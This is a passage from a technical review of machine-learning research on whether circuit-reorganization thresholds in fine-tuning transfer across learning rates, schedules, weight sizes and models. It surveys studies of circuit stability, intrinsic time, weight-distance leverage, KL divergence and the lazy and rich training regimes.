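Two searches of an unchanged model can give different circuits even with the same method and cut-off. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which a sequence of random words starts to repeat and the model has to continue it. They repeated each search with new words that were about as common as the old ones. The overlap in connections between the original and repeat circuits was 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million weights) but 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion).

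In the largest model, an overlap of 0.4 between the circuits before and after fine-tuning would therefore not be evidence that the circuit changed. The same caution applies to the refusal circuits that Yu and colleagues tracked.

The different circuits in the copying task appear to do the same job, so a circuit can look different without the model having a different mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits found with rare words and with common words. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. Moving the cut-off to the next value they tested changed the size of the circuits two- to threefold but had little effect on this result.

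The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests then found differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits could do. For fine-tuning, this suggests both counting the connections that the old and new circuits share and testing whether the old circuit can still do the new one's work.

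Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, attribute much of the instability to variation between examples. Even when they measured a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across examples was about half its mean. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over a limited set of examples leaves some of this noise, and the cut-off then turns small differences in the averages into different circuits. When they resampled the examples, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. They tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

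Better methods can remove part of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a scoring method whose circuits agreed between samples at least as well as those from the standard method. But they found other differences that better scoring won't remove, because a model can use different circuits for different phrasings of one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. If researchers changed the mix of sentence patterns between two checkpoints, the circuit would seem to reorganize even if the model had not changed.

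### Faithfulness scores can shift without the circuit

Researchers usually check a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. In a test of verb agreement, they might change "The books on the table" to "The book on the table" and measure how far the preference shifts towards a singular verb:

faithfulness = shift produced by the circuit / shift produced by the full model

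A perfect score is 1. Because the score divides the circuit's shift by the full model's shift, it becomes erratic when the full model's shift is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early in fine-tuning the full model shifts by 0.02 and the circuit by 0.05, for a score of 2.5. Later the full model shifts by 0.80 and the circuit by 0.77, for a score of 0.96. The second score is much closer to 1, although the circuit was off by 0.03 both times. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on individual examples often arise this way, when the model's own behaviour is weak.

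This problem is likely to be worst near the start of fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task, because the behaviour is still weak then. A researcher would look for an early threshold in the same period, and could mistake the point where the score settles near 1 for the formation of a circuit when the model has only become more confident.

The score also depends on which connections the researchers leave active. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored each circuit with only its selected connections active, and then with every outgoing connection from its components active. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit could therefore pass under the second method and fail under the first at the same checkpoint.

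### Random removals and distant checkpoints

Another common test is to remove the circuit and see how far accuracy falls. Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so Li and Subramani also removed the same number and type of components at random from outside the circuit. They counted only the extra accuracy lost when the circuit was removed, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

They applied this test to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.2 billion weights, from a pretraining run of about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Eight checkpoints came from the main stage. The other two came after short final stages on curated data, during which the learning rate fell. These two scored 93% to 98% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Removing a circuit chosen from the top 30% of components lowered accuracy to 28–30%, while random removals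 lowered it to 38–63%. But with a circuit from the top 10%, random removals lowered accuracy just as much. The choice of cut-off therefore determined whether the model seemed to depend on the circuit.

For most of the main stage, the model scored close to chance on several tasks, so removing a circuit could lower accuracy only slightly. A circuit could therefore exist without the test detecting it. It would seem to form only once accuracy was high enough for its removal to cause a measurable drop.

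The final stages roughly resemble fine-tuning because they continue training on a smaller, selected dataset. One task was to identify which of two named people receives an object. During most of the main stage, removing the circuit formed from the top 30% of components caused an extra loss of 50% to 70% of the model's accuracy. After the final stages, this extra loss was only 9% to 13%. The model may have come to rely on other components, but there were no checkpoints within those stages to show when.

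The wide spacing between checkpoints affects the main stage too. Li and Subramani measured the share of each example's circuit made up of components that recurred in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the later decline fell between the checkpoints at 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, which are too far apart to show whether it was sudden. The later checkpoint is more than five times as far into training as the earlier one, so if a rule predicted that doubling the learning rate would halve the onset, the difference could easily go undetected.

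## Does a step threshold only record how far the weights have moved?

A threshold measured in steps mostly reflects the learning rate and schedule, because these determine how far each step moves the weights. Correcting for them should therefore help a threshold transfer, and often does for training losses, but no single correction works for every kind of change. Distance also doesn't fully explain a threshold, because the weights can move equally far in two runs and change the model's behaviour by very different amounts.

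### Steady and random movement

As in the grammar experiments, the distance moved under Adam grows with the number of steps if the updates agree in direction, but only with the square root of that number if they are random. In a hypothetical example, a circuit reorganizes once its weights have moved by 0.001.

| Learning rate | Steps needed if updates agree | Steps needed if updates are random |
|---|---|---|
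| 0.00001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00002 | 50 | 2,500 |

A developer who knew only that reorganization began at step 100 could therefore predict that, at twice the learning rate, it would begin at step 50 if the weights moved steadily or at step 25 if they moved randomly.

Weights seem to move more steadily under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The values clustered near 0.8 under reinforcement learning and around 0.4 under supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. A weight that wandered at random would still have an average R² of about 0.44, so the supervised result is not evidence of steady movement.

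*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found an even better fit, with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices, after reducing each matrix's movement to its main direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random walk in many dimensions, reduced the same way, also follows a nearly straight line, with an R² of roughly 0.96 to 0.99. The results for individual weights are more informative.

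The rule that each step moves a weight by the learning rate can also fail because of rounding. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, studied training that keeps the weights only in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers bf16 can represent are wider for larger numbers, and rounding cancels any update smaller than half a gap. At a learning rate of 0.000005, about 90% of the weights in a half-billion-weight model could never move. When the updates were accumulated in a more precise copy of the weights, the model moved 1.5 to 14 times further at this rate and at a lower one. Two teams could therefore use the same learning rate and number of steps but move their models by very different distances.

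### Intrinsic time and the effect of a schedule

Most runs change the learning rate as they go, so multiplying the number of steps by a single rate isn't enough. Intrinsic time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far:

*T*(*n*) = η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₙ*

According to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), this sum measures training progress more accurately than the number of steps does. Under Adam, it also roughly equals the distance each weight has moved, if the weight's updates go in the same direction.

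Suppose a change needs as much intrinsic time as 100 steps at the peak learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero over *N* steps, the first *n* steps are equivalent to *n* − *n*²/(2*N*) steps at the peak rate. The onset of the change then depends heavily on the planned length of the run.

| Schedule | Step at which the change occurs |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 100 |
| Linear decay over 1,000 steps | about 106 |
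| Linear decay over 200 steps | 200 |
| Linear decay over 150 steps | never |

The learning rates in the 150-step run add up to only 75 steps at the peak rate. A researcher who looked only at that run might conclude that fine-tuning leaves the circuit intact, even though a slightly longer schedule would have changed it.

If the updates are random, the squares of the learning rates add up instead. Linear decay then gives a third of the total that a constant rate would give over the same number of steps, rather than half. A change that takes 100 steps at a constant rate would need a schedule of at least 300 steps, not 200.

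A warm-up also makes step numbers misleading. If the 50-step warm-up in the arithmetic runs described earlier was linear, the first 25 steps were equivalent to only about six at the full learning rate. The first checkpoint therefore came earlier in training than its step number suggests, so there was less training before it in which a threshold could have gone unnoticed.

The learning rate schedule can greatly affect how far the weights move. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured this distance over 1,000 late training steps in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. The distance averaged 68.4 units at a constant learning rate but only 0.85 under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. According to the paper, a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since some of the movement may be random.

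Fine-tuning also provides direct evidence that intrinsic time can work. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) pretrained models with six million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps needed stayed constant, and lowering the rate further no longer reduced forgetting. At higher rates, the models forgot more English by the time they reached the same Spanish loss. Intrinsic time therefore seems most reliable when the learning rate is low.

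Some apparent effects of the learning rate may just be differences in intrinsic time. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting than at 0.0001, but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. If the schedules have the same shape, ten epochs at the smaller rate provide only half the intrinsic time of two epochs at the larger one, so the model trained at the smaller rate may not have trained for long enough.

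### Runs with equal intrinsic time can still differ

Li, Chen and colleagues didn't expect intrinsic time to determine the loss by itself. They developed functional scaling laws, which predict the loss throughout a run from its whole learning-rate schedule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, write the law for the avoidable part of the loss at step *k* as

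loss(*k*) ≈ *S*(*tₖ*) + Σ *K*(*tₖ* − *tⱼ*) η*ⱼ*²

Here *tₖ* is the intrinsic time at step *k*. *S* is the error that remains because the model hasn't finished learning, and it falls as intrinsic time grows. The sum over all earlier steps *j* represents noise. Each batch is a random sample of the data, so each step adds an error proportional to the square of its learning rate. *K* is the share of that error that remains after further training.

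A high learning rate therefore speeds up learning but adds more noise. Lowering the rate late in the run reduces new noise while the old noise decays. Two schedules can have the same total intrinsic time but leave different amounts of noise at the end.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, tested this on a language model with 30 million weights. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is simpler than Adam and makes updates proportional to the error signal. After 196,608 steps at a constant learning rate, they made eleven copies of the model and continued training them on the same data in the same order. The learning rate fell at a different speed in each copy, and every copy stopped at the same intrinsic time. The copies whose rates fell faster had lower losses, though the benefit shrank at the fastest decays, so intrinsic time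 alone did not determine the loss.

The copies also used very different amounts of data. According to the schedule formula, the constant-rate copy needed about 14,000 steps to reach the final intrinsic time, while the copy with the fastest decay needed about 1.15 million. The experiment shows that intrinsic time doesn't determine the loss, but it can't separate the benefit of a low learning rate from that of eighty times as much data. It also used only one seed.

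A second experiment controlled for the data. Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise, and so does lowering the learning rate, which suggests that the amount of noise depends on the ratio of the two:

*r* = batch size / learning rate

The researchers trained a model with 300 million weights, following the same path of *r* in two ways. One run kept the batch at 16 examples and lowered the learning rate, while the other kept the rate fixed and enlarged the batch. At the end of one schedule, the first run took ten steps of 16 examples at a tenth of the rate for every step of 160 examples in the second. Their losses nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time, although the first run had taken many more steps.

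This example shows why step counts don't transfer, since ten steps in one run had the same effect as one step in the other. But the right correction also depends on the training algorithm. With Muon, a newer algorithm, the losses lined up only when the researchers summed the squares of the learning rates and replaced *r* with the batch size divided by the squared rate. They chose this version after a short calibration and didn't derive it from theory.

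These experiments all measured pretraining losses, and both groups derived their laws from simplified models with fixed internal features, where training only changes how strongly the model uses each feature. Such a model can't reorganize the way circuits do. The laws show how to correct for the schedule when predicting loss, but not whether the same correction would work for circuits.

### The size of the weights matters too

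The same update has less effect on a large weight matrix than on a small one. Many layers in a transformer rescale their activity to a standard size, so the direction of the weights matters more than their overall size, and a given update turns a large matrix less. The effective learning rate takes this into account:

effective learning rate = learning rate / size of the weights

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, ran experiments in which the ordinary learning rate rose, fell or oscillated. They adjusted the size of the weights at every step so that the effective rate matched that of a reference run. Across 26 comparisons, in models with 100 million to a billion weights, the median difference in loss was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. Changing only the seed for the initial weights shifted the loss more, by 0.011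 in one representative setup, and changing the order of the data shifted it by 0.016.

This also explains how weight decay can affect a threshold, because shrinking the weights raises the effective rate even when the learning rate stays the same. When the researchers turned off weight decay and adjusted the learning rate to restore the original effective rate, the loss followed almost the same curve as before.

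The match was less precise in some architectures. Removing an extra normalization step from the attention layers raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and also holding the adjustable scales in the other normalization layers constant raised it to 0.0184. The match also worsened when the learning rate oscillated quickly. The researchers can't fully explain why the match is so close, because transformers aren't completely insensitive to the size of their weights.

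These losses are again from pretraining. The size of the weights often changes little during fine-tuning, so the effective rate would mostly follow the ordinary learning rate within a single run. The correction could matter more when comparing models. If one model's weights are twice as large as another's, the same learning rate gives it half the effective rate, and it should need about twice as many steps. Liu and colleagues didn't test this prediction on fine-tuned models or circuits.

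### What happened when researchers varied the rate in fine-tuning

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, provide a direct test in fine-tuning, though of behaviour rather than circuits. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with seven or eight billion weights that write out their reasoning before answering. The training data was 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section. Two of the models stopped producing usable reasoning on chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

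The researchers repeated the training at learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00002. At lower rates, the models generally kept their reasoning for longer but also learned less chemistry. The delay was clearest in Llama-R1-8B, where the point of collapse shifted with the rate. In two other models, reasoning on chemistry questions collapsed quickly at every rate.

This is what we would expect if the threshold depends on distance rather than steps, but the sweep can't show whether halving the rate doubles the onset step, because each rate had only one run and the researchers tested the models only every 100 steps. Each run lasted about 2,000 steps, with a warm-up followed by cosine decay. If the rate fell to zero, the fastest run had accumulated as much intrinsic time by about step 350 as the slowest run did in total. A collapse after that point in the fastest run might therefore never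 happen in the slowest one.

Another result from the same study is harder to explain by how far the weights moved. Llama-R1-8B lost all its usable reasoning on chemistry questions when the training examples left out the reasoning section. When the examples included an empty reasoning section instead, 71% of its responses still contained usable reasoning at the end of training. The learning rate, schedule and questions were the same, so the two runs had the same intrinsic time, and correcting for the learning rate cannot explain the difference between them.

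Thresholds may be better measured by progress on the new task than by steps or intrinsic time. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studied a collapse during fine-tuning that reverses once the model has learned the new facts. Varying the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the lowest point of the collapse by a factor of three, but that point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. The accuracy did vary with the number of new facts, and when there were fewer, the lowest point came later in learning.

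The collapse was also deeper at higher learning rates. If the learning rate only changed the speed of training, the model would go through the same states at every rate, and the collapse would be equally deep. Higher rates may change what the model learns, for example by moving it from the lazy regime, in which its internal features barely change, to the rich regime, in which they change substantially.

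A step may also do more damage when the model is still bad at the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a model can forget in one step of SGD, which is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current training loss. At a fixed learning rate, the limit halves when the loss falls from 4 to 1. Early steps could therefore matter more than later ones with the same rate, whereas intrinsic time counts them equally. However, actual forgetting could be much lower than the limit.

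### The same distance can have very different effects

Measuring the weight distance directly would avoid having to reconstruct it from the learning rates. But Shiromani found that the effect of a given distance varies enormously. The study estimates how much an update changes the model's predictions and compares this with the effect of a random update of the same size:

leverage = effect of the actual update / effect of a random update of equal size

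A leverage of 1 means the update changes the predictions no more than a random one would. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15% of their size, with a leverage of about 5. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, typically moved the weights of released models by 0.1% or less. Its leverage ranged from 378 to 22,570. A distance threshold set on supervised fine-tuning would therefore be useless for preference training, which moves the weights less than 1% as far but can still change behaviour considerably.

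Leverage also falls during a run. In one supervised run, it fell as distance^(−1.29). The estimated change in the predictions is proportional to leverage × distance², so it grew as distance^0.71. Doubling the distance multiplied the estimated change by about 1.6, rather than by 4 as constant leverage would imply.

Distance was more useful within a single model and training method. In a model with half a billion weights, preference training had a leverage of 158 to 188 at a distance of 0.1%, with batches of 8 or 128 examples and a constant or falling learning rate. Runs of 10,000 steps also matched runs of 600 steps at the distances both reached. In these experiments, distance predicted leverage fairly well regardless of batch size, schedule or run length.

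But even this didn't hold in every setup. When another model was trained on preferences with a different loss, leverage was about 2,236 with batches of 128 and only 500 with batches of 8, at the same distance and learning rate. At equal distances, supervised fine-tuning also had four to six times as much leverage in a model with seven billion weights as in the one with half a billion. A threshold in weight distance might therefore transfer between schedules, but probably not between models or training methods.

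### How far the outputs have moved

A different approach is to measure how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) log(*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability after fine-tuning. The sum, taken over all possible answers, is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if fine-tuning has made the original model's favoured answers very unlikely. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task, so they needed no data from the old tasks.

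They compared it with other measures in a small image network. They trained the network to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They fitted a curve relating each measure to the amount of forgetting.

| Measure | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.96 |
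| Weight change (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forgetting was sometimes small when the weights moved far and large when they moved little. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed nearly the same curve. Two supervised runs with different but equally correct labels also followed the same curve, even though they forgot different amounts at the same score on the new task.

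The researchers then designed fully correct labels that kept the outputs as close as possible to the original ones. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on where training moves the outputs than on the training method.

The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They reported the comparison with weight change only for the image network, so the size of the advantage in language models is less clear.

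KL divergence is a practical measure of training progress because a developer can compute it during training, and it automatically reflects the learning rate, schedule and batch size as far as these affect the outputs. But Shenfeld and colleagues used it to predict the amount of forgetting, not when a circuit starts to change. They also fitted smooth curves, which don't show a threshold at any particular divergence.

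Output divergence could also miss slow internal changes. In the test where Luo and colleagues modified the loss, the representations of the deleted rules kept decaying after suppression had levelled off. The divergence due to those rules would presumably have levelled off too, so this measure would have barely changed while the representations continued to decay.

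## Does the learning rate decide which mechanism results, or only when?

The learning rate can affect which internal features a fine-tuned model ends up with, as well as how soon they change. This is easy to show in a very small model, and experiments on language models suggest the same, although they measured internal activity rather than circuits. A correction such as intrinsic time could convert the onset in a fast run into the onset in a slow one if the learning rate affected only timing, but if it also affects the outcome, a circuit might reorganize in the fast run and never in the slow one.

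### Lazy and rich training in a model with two weights

One example is a model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, whose output is their product. We can think of *u* as an internal feature and *v* as the readout, which sets how strongly the output uses that feature. Training has to raise the output by 1.

If both weights start at 10, the output is 100, and raising each weight to about 10.05 increases the output by 1. This model is in the lazy regime, because it fits the new target while its feature changes by only 0.5%. If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01, and each weight has to grow to about 1.005, ten times its original size, to produce the same increase. This model is in the rich regime, because it has to build the feature to fit the target. Reorganization is more likely in the rich regime, since in the lazy regime each component keeps computing nearly what it did before.

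In this example the regime depends on the size of the starting weights. The learning rate matters because of sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Near a minimum with sharpness *S*, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes a weight's distance *d* from the minimum to

*d* × (1 − η*S*)

The distance shrinks only if *S* is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there.

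Suppose pretraining left the small model at *u* = 4 and *v* = 0.2, and the target output is now 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at any solution is *u*² + *v*². At a learning rate of 0.01, training settles at *u* = 4.00 and *v* = 0.25, so the readout *v* changes while the feature *u* stays almost the same. The sharpness there is about 16, so training cannot settle there at any rate above 0.124. At a rate of 0.15, the output swings back and forth around the target, and the swings reduce *u* until training settles at about *u* = 3.1 and *v* = 0.32.

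Both runs solve the task perfectly, but the one with the higher learning rate has lost almost a quarter of the feature. Extra steps at the lower rate would not produce the same result, because that run has no error left to correct. Rescaling to intrinsic time therefore doesn't make the two runs match. It does work well below the limit, where changing the rate changes little except the number of steps.

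### Language models can fine-tune lazily

An early test of whether language models fine-tune lazily came from Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Their definition of lazy, or "kernel", behaviour has two parts. The first is that a linear approximation should describe the fine-tuned model's output:

*f*(θ) ≈ *f*(θ₀) + ∇*f*(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the pretrained weights, θ is the fine-tuned weights, and ∇*f*(θ₀) is how sensitive the output is to each weight. The second part is that these sensitivities should stay about the same during training.

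The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight of the tasks consistently met their criteria for lazy behaviour. They chose the cut-offs by hand, and the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so "lazy" describes these runs only loosely.

The prompt also mattered. When the researchers presented the task as a sentence with a blank to fill in, a method that kept the sensitivities fixed came within 3 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks. Without such a prompt, the gap on those tasks was as large as 16 points. Two developers using the same examples and learning rate could therefore train in different regimes if only one used such a prompt.

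On one task, the learning rate may have affected which mechanism resulted. The fixed-sensitivity method sorted news articles by topic about as well as fine-tuning did, yet fine-tuning with Adam did not behave lazily. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task lazily, but that their search for the most accurate run selected a larger rate.

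### Equal training loss, different internal features

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) made a more direct comparison in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on examples of good assistant answers. They kept the learning rate constant after a 20-step warm-up, so differences between schedules could not affect the result. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal activity had rotated further from the original model's.

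The researchers measured rotation as the average angle between the main directions of activity in the two models, which is zero if the directions are the same. In one of the four models, they also tracked individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into more interpretable parts. The two measures agreed almost perfectly.

To find the cause, Rofin and colleagues examined how the loss and the angle changed along individual steps at the start of training. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each increase in length brought a smaller further drop in the loss. In an invented example, a short step lowers the loss by 0.9 and rotates the activity by 1 unit, while a step five times as long lowers the loss by 2.5 and rotates it by 5 units. Three short steps would then lower the loss by 2.7, slightly more than the long step, with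 only 3 units of rotation.

This is a problem for thresholds based on training loss. If a circuit reorganized after a certain amount of rotation, it would do so at a higher loss in the faster run. But the comparison doesn't rule out a threshold in weight distance, because the runs at higher rates may have moved further by the time they reached the same loss. The effect is also gradual, and the paper reports no particular rate at which lazy training becomes rich.

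The researchers reproduced the pattern in a diagonal linear network, which is like having a copy of the two-weight model for each input feature. Of the network's 100 features, some mattered only for pretraining, some only for fine-tuning and some for both. The researchers fine-tuned the network at two learning rates until the training loss was almost zero. The run at the lower rate largely kept the pretrained features that the new task didn't need, while the higher-rate run lost much of them.

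That result comes from a simulation, not a proof. Rofin and colleagues explain it with a 2023 theoretical analysis by Mathieu Even and colleagues, which shows that large learning rates keep such networks close to the sharpness limit. Training then behaves as if the network had started with smaller weights, which pushes the network towards the rich regime.

The same limit is less certain to apply to language models, because they train on random batches, usually with Adam, which changes the form of the limit. The experiments on language models support the prediction that higher learning rates change features more, but they do not establish that sharpness is the reason.

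### What a lower rate failed to teach

Jain and colleagues had already compared two learning rates for fine-tuning in their controlled models, a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The models learned to count letters in artificial strings. During pretraining they mostly counted "a", and during fine-tuning they had to count "b".

The researchers varied how useful the pretrained skills were. In one version, 30% of the counting examples in pretraining were about "b", which gave the model a strongly relevant skill, meaning one it could turn into a general solution. In another, only 0.1% were about "b", so the model had to rely on its ability to count "a", which was only weakly relevant. That ability helped because the researchers had planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data, where "b" often appeared exactly once more than "a". The model could get the right answer by adding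 one to its count of "a", but this failed on strings without the pattern.

Models with a strongly relevant skill learned to count "b" properly. Those with only the weakly relevant skill did so only at the larger learning rate, and only if the shortcut failed on some training examples. At the smaller rate, they didn't learn the task.

The internal measurements followed a similar pattern. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the count of "a" from the model's internal activity after fine-tuning. The classifier generally still worked, and lost accuracy only when the larger rate was combined with the weakly relevant skill. The researchers also programmed the attention heads of other models directly. These heads kept attending to "a" after fine-tuning at the smaller rate, and changed what they attended to only at the larger rate with data that contained no shortcut. These results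 are close to evidence about circuits, and they suggest that the learning rate and the training data jointly determine whether a model replaces its old mechanism.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the learning rate's effect on the outcome from its effect on speed. If both runs had the same number of steps and the same schedule, the one at the smaller rate had only a tenth of the intrinsic time. Some of the failures at the smaller rate could therefore have come from stopping too early.

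### Attention can change in opposite directions

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) varied the learning rate more systematically. Xia fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify either satellite images or pet breeds. The 80 runs covered every combination of the two datasets, two methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), four learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and five seeds.

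Xia used entropy to measure how widely the model spread its attention over an image, with higher entropy meaning a wider spread. The table gives the average change in entropy from the original model.

| Dataset | Method | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full fine-tuning | +1.83% | −3.99% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | positive at all four rates (+0.68% to +1.50%) | |
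| Pets | Full fine-tuning | negative at all four rates (−1.57% to −3.63%) | |
| Pets | LoRA | +0.01% | −0.75% |

Under full fine-tuning on satellite images, attention broadened at low learning rates and narrowed at higher ones. If attention changed in only one direction during training, the learning rate couldn't cause this reversal just by changing the speed. But attention may first broaden and then narrow in every run, with the slowest runs ending while it was still broadening. The comparison covers only the original and fine-tuned models, so it can't distinguish this from two separate outcomes.

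The reversal also didn't occur on pet images, where full fine-tuning narrowed attention at every rate. The effect depended on the version of CLIP too. In supplementary runs on satellite images, full fine-tuning broadened attention in a version that divides images into smaller patches, but produced little change or mild narrowing in the main version. A critical learning rate measured on one dataset or version would therefore be a poor guide to another.

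Differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to explain by pace alone. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19% accuracy on pets, so the two methods didn't make equal progress at the same rate. But at the best rate for each method, both reached about 91% to 92%. The LoRA models still scored 51.9% on a set of general image categories that they hadn't trained on, compared with 5.0% for full fine-tuning and 60.2% for the original CLIP.

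Models with broader attention tended to keep more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.61 on satellite images and 0.90 on pets. Xia treats attention as describing how much the model has changed, not as causing the loss of general ability. The study didn't identify circuits, so it can't show whether the same heads still performed the same functions.

### Choices made before pretraining can select the regime

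A learning rate that is safe for one pretrained model may not be safe for another. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the starting weights affect the result. Its theory assumes infinitely small steps, so the learning rate plays no role, and any differences it predicts would remain even if the rate were perfectly corrected for.

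The theory covers diagonal linear networks with fewer fine-tuning examples than features, where many different solutions fit the data. Anguita and colleagues prove which one fine-tuning reaches. It is the solution with the lowest total penalty, where each feature's penalty depends on what pretraining did to that feature. If the weights were very small before pretraining, the penalty depends on the quantity

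κ = 2(1 + λ)|*b*| + γ²

Here *b* is the strength the feature gained during pretraining, and γ is the size of the readout weights at the start of fine-tuning. λ measures the relative size of the two layers before pretraining, from −1 when the readout layer is much larger to 1 when the feature layer is much larger.

When a feature's new strength is well above κ, its penalty grows roughly in proportion to that strength, which favours solutions that use a few strong features (rich behaviour). When the new strength is well below κ, the penalty grows with the square of the strength, which favours solutions that use many weak features (lazy behaviour). Pretraining affects the result through *b*, but this effect disappears if λ is close to −1 or γ is very large. The paper distinguishes four regimes.

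| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | Reusing pretrained features with little change | Very small initial weights, λ near 1 |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | A small selection of features, with a preference for pretrained ones | Small initial weights, intermediate λ |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, whether old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
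| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, whether old or new | Very large initial weights or large γ |

The researchers also prove that a network can't maximize both its preference for a few features and its preference for pretrained ones at the same time. Their formula for the error on new data relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formula's predictions matched simulations.

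The tests on more realistic networks used image classifiers and small transformers that did modular arithmetic, not language models. In the main test, the researchers pretrained an image network on 98 categories and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this with 50 random splits. Changing the sizes of the initial weights affected accuracy broadly as the theory predicted, although the order of the individual settings wasn't always consistent.

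The theorem describes where fine-tuning ends, so it doesn't predict the step at which a feature starts to change. But it shows that two networks can learn the same pretraining task perfectly and still fine-tune in different regimes. In such a case, a developer couldn't choose the right correction from the fine-tuning settings alone.

### Longer pretraining makes models easier to disturb

The length of pretraining matters as well. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, saved at different stages of pretraining. The model itself kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on assistant answers, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on several tests of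 reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers didn't see this decline in a model with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

They then pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and fine-tuned them with fixed settings. At the same learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning damaged its ability to predict general web text. Adding random noise of a fixed size, which moved the weights equally far in every model, also did more damage after longer pretraining. A threshold in weight distance might therefore not transfer from an early checkpoint to a later one, even if the distance is measured exactly.

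A simplified linear model offers an explanation. It learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise with standard deviation *s* then disturbs the weights, learning the *n*th feature changes the loss of the disturbed model by at least

(2*ds*² − σₙ) × σₙ

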